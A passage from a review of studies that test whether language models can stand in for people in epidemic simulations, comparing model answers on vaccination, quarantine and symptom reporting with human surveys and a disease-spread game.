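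Newer models still choose more consistently than people in some settings. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report that larger and more advanced models answer more like people on tasks about preferences, but often rationally on tasks about beliefs. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took a gamble 99% of the time when the gamble's expected value was higher than the sure amount and 3% of the time when it was lower. These results concern the models' own choices, so they don't show whether the models would now predict people's choices better. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more inclined to cooperate than people. That would matter in a simulated epidemic, where most of the benefit of a precaution goes to others.

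### Simulated people in an epidemic

Researchers have begun to use language models as stand-ins for people, because repeated surveys are slow and expensive. In an early attempt, *Can A Society of Generative Agents Simulate Human Behavior* (2025), simulated people reproduced some features of vaccine hesitancy but gave answers that did not fit the profiles the researchers had assigned them.

Marciaga, Pham and colleagues (2026) used a US flu survey in *Generating Public Health Responses using Survey-Augmented Large Language Models*. They gave four language models descriptions of two groups, one with mostly positive and one with mostly negative attitudes to vaccination, and a few real answers from each group. The table compares the share vaccinated in the last survey round they tested, from autumn 2019.

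| | Positive attitudes | Negative attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 49% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 53% | 53% |

Each simulated figure is rough because it comes from only a few dozen simulated people, but all eight are too high. Half of the real people who favoured vaccination had not been vaccinated, and the models understated that gap. But three of the four models gave attitudes far too little influence on vaccination. Assuming that people act on their beliefs would have given attitudes too much influence, so excessive rationality does not explain all of the models' errors.

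Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Perception to Behavior*, compared GPT-4o's predictions about 11 precautions with surveys of Beijing residents. They gave the model each resident's background and self-reported rating of the risk. Its predictions passed the researchers' test for 8 of the precautions, and for 9 when the prompt included some real answers. The predictions for mask wearing failed when the researchers moved from the 2020 survey to the 2021 one.

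The test was lenient, counting a prediction as accurate unless it differed significantly from the survey at the 0.001 level. With at most 120 people on each side, the simulated and real answers could differ by about 25 percentage points somewhere on the scale and still pass.

The wording of the question also matters. Khaokaew, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *An Infectious Disease Spread Simulation Based on Large Language Model Decision Making*, simulated residents of Atlanta and San Francisco who developed flu symptoms. When asked only whether they would report the symptoms, nearly 90% said they would. When the prompt also described testing and possible quarantine, the share fell sharply in Atlanta and slightly in San Francisco. Real people also readily promise to cooperate when they aren't thinking about the burdens, as the British survey on isolation found.

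*The Epi-LLM Framework* (2026), by Ferencz, Keeling and colleagues, comes closest to a matched comparison of people and language models. People at the American University of Iraq-Baghdad played a phone game in which a disease spread among the players. Each day a player could earn 5 points by quarantining or 10 or 15 by staying active, and a player who died lost everything. The researchers gave models the same choice, along with health beliefs taken from the players' surveys.

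Simulated players who thought the disease was severe quarantined more, as the human players did. The effect of the cost on human players depended on how strong their health beliefs were, but the models did not reproduce this. The researchers suggest that training may have favoured approved answers such as quarantining, or that the models treated preventing infections as the aim of the game. They ran each model only once, so chance could explain some of the differences between models.

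Apart from this game, these studies checked their simulations against what people said or against other estimates, not against observed behavior. In Ugunja, most people said they wore masks but few did, so a model that matched the interviews perfectly would have predicted an epidemic as if most people wore masks.
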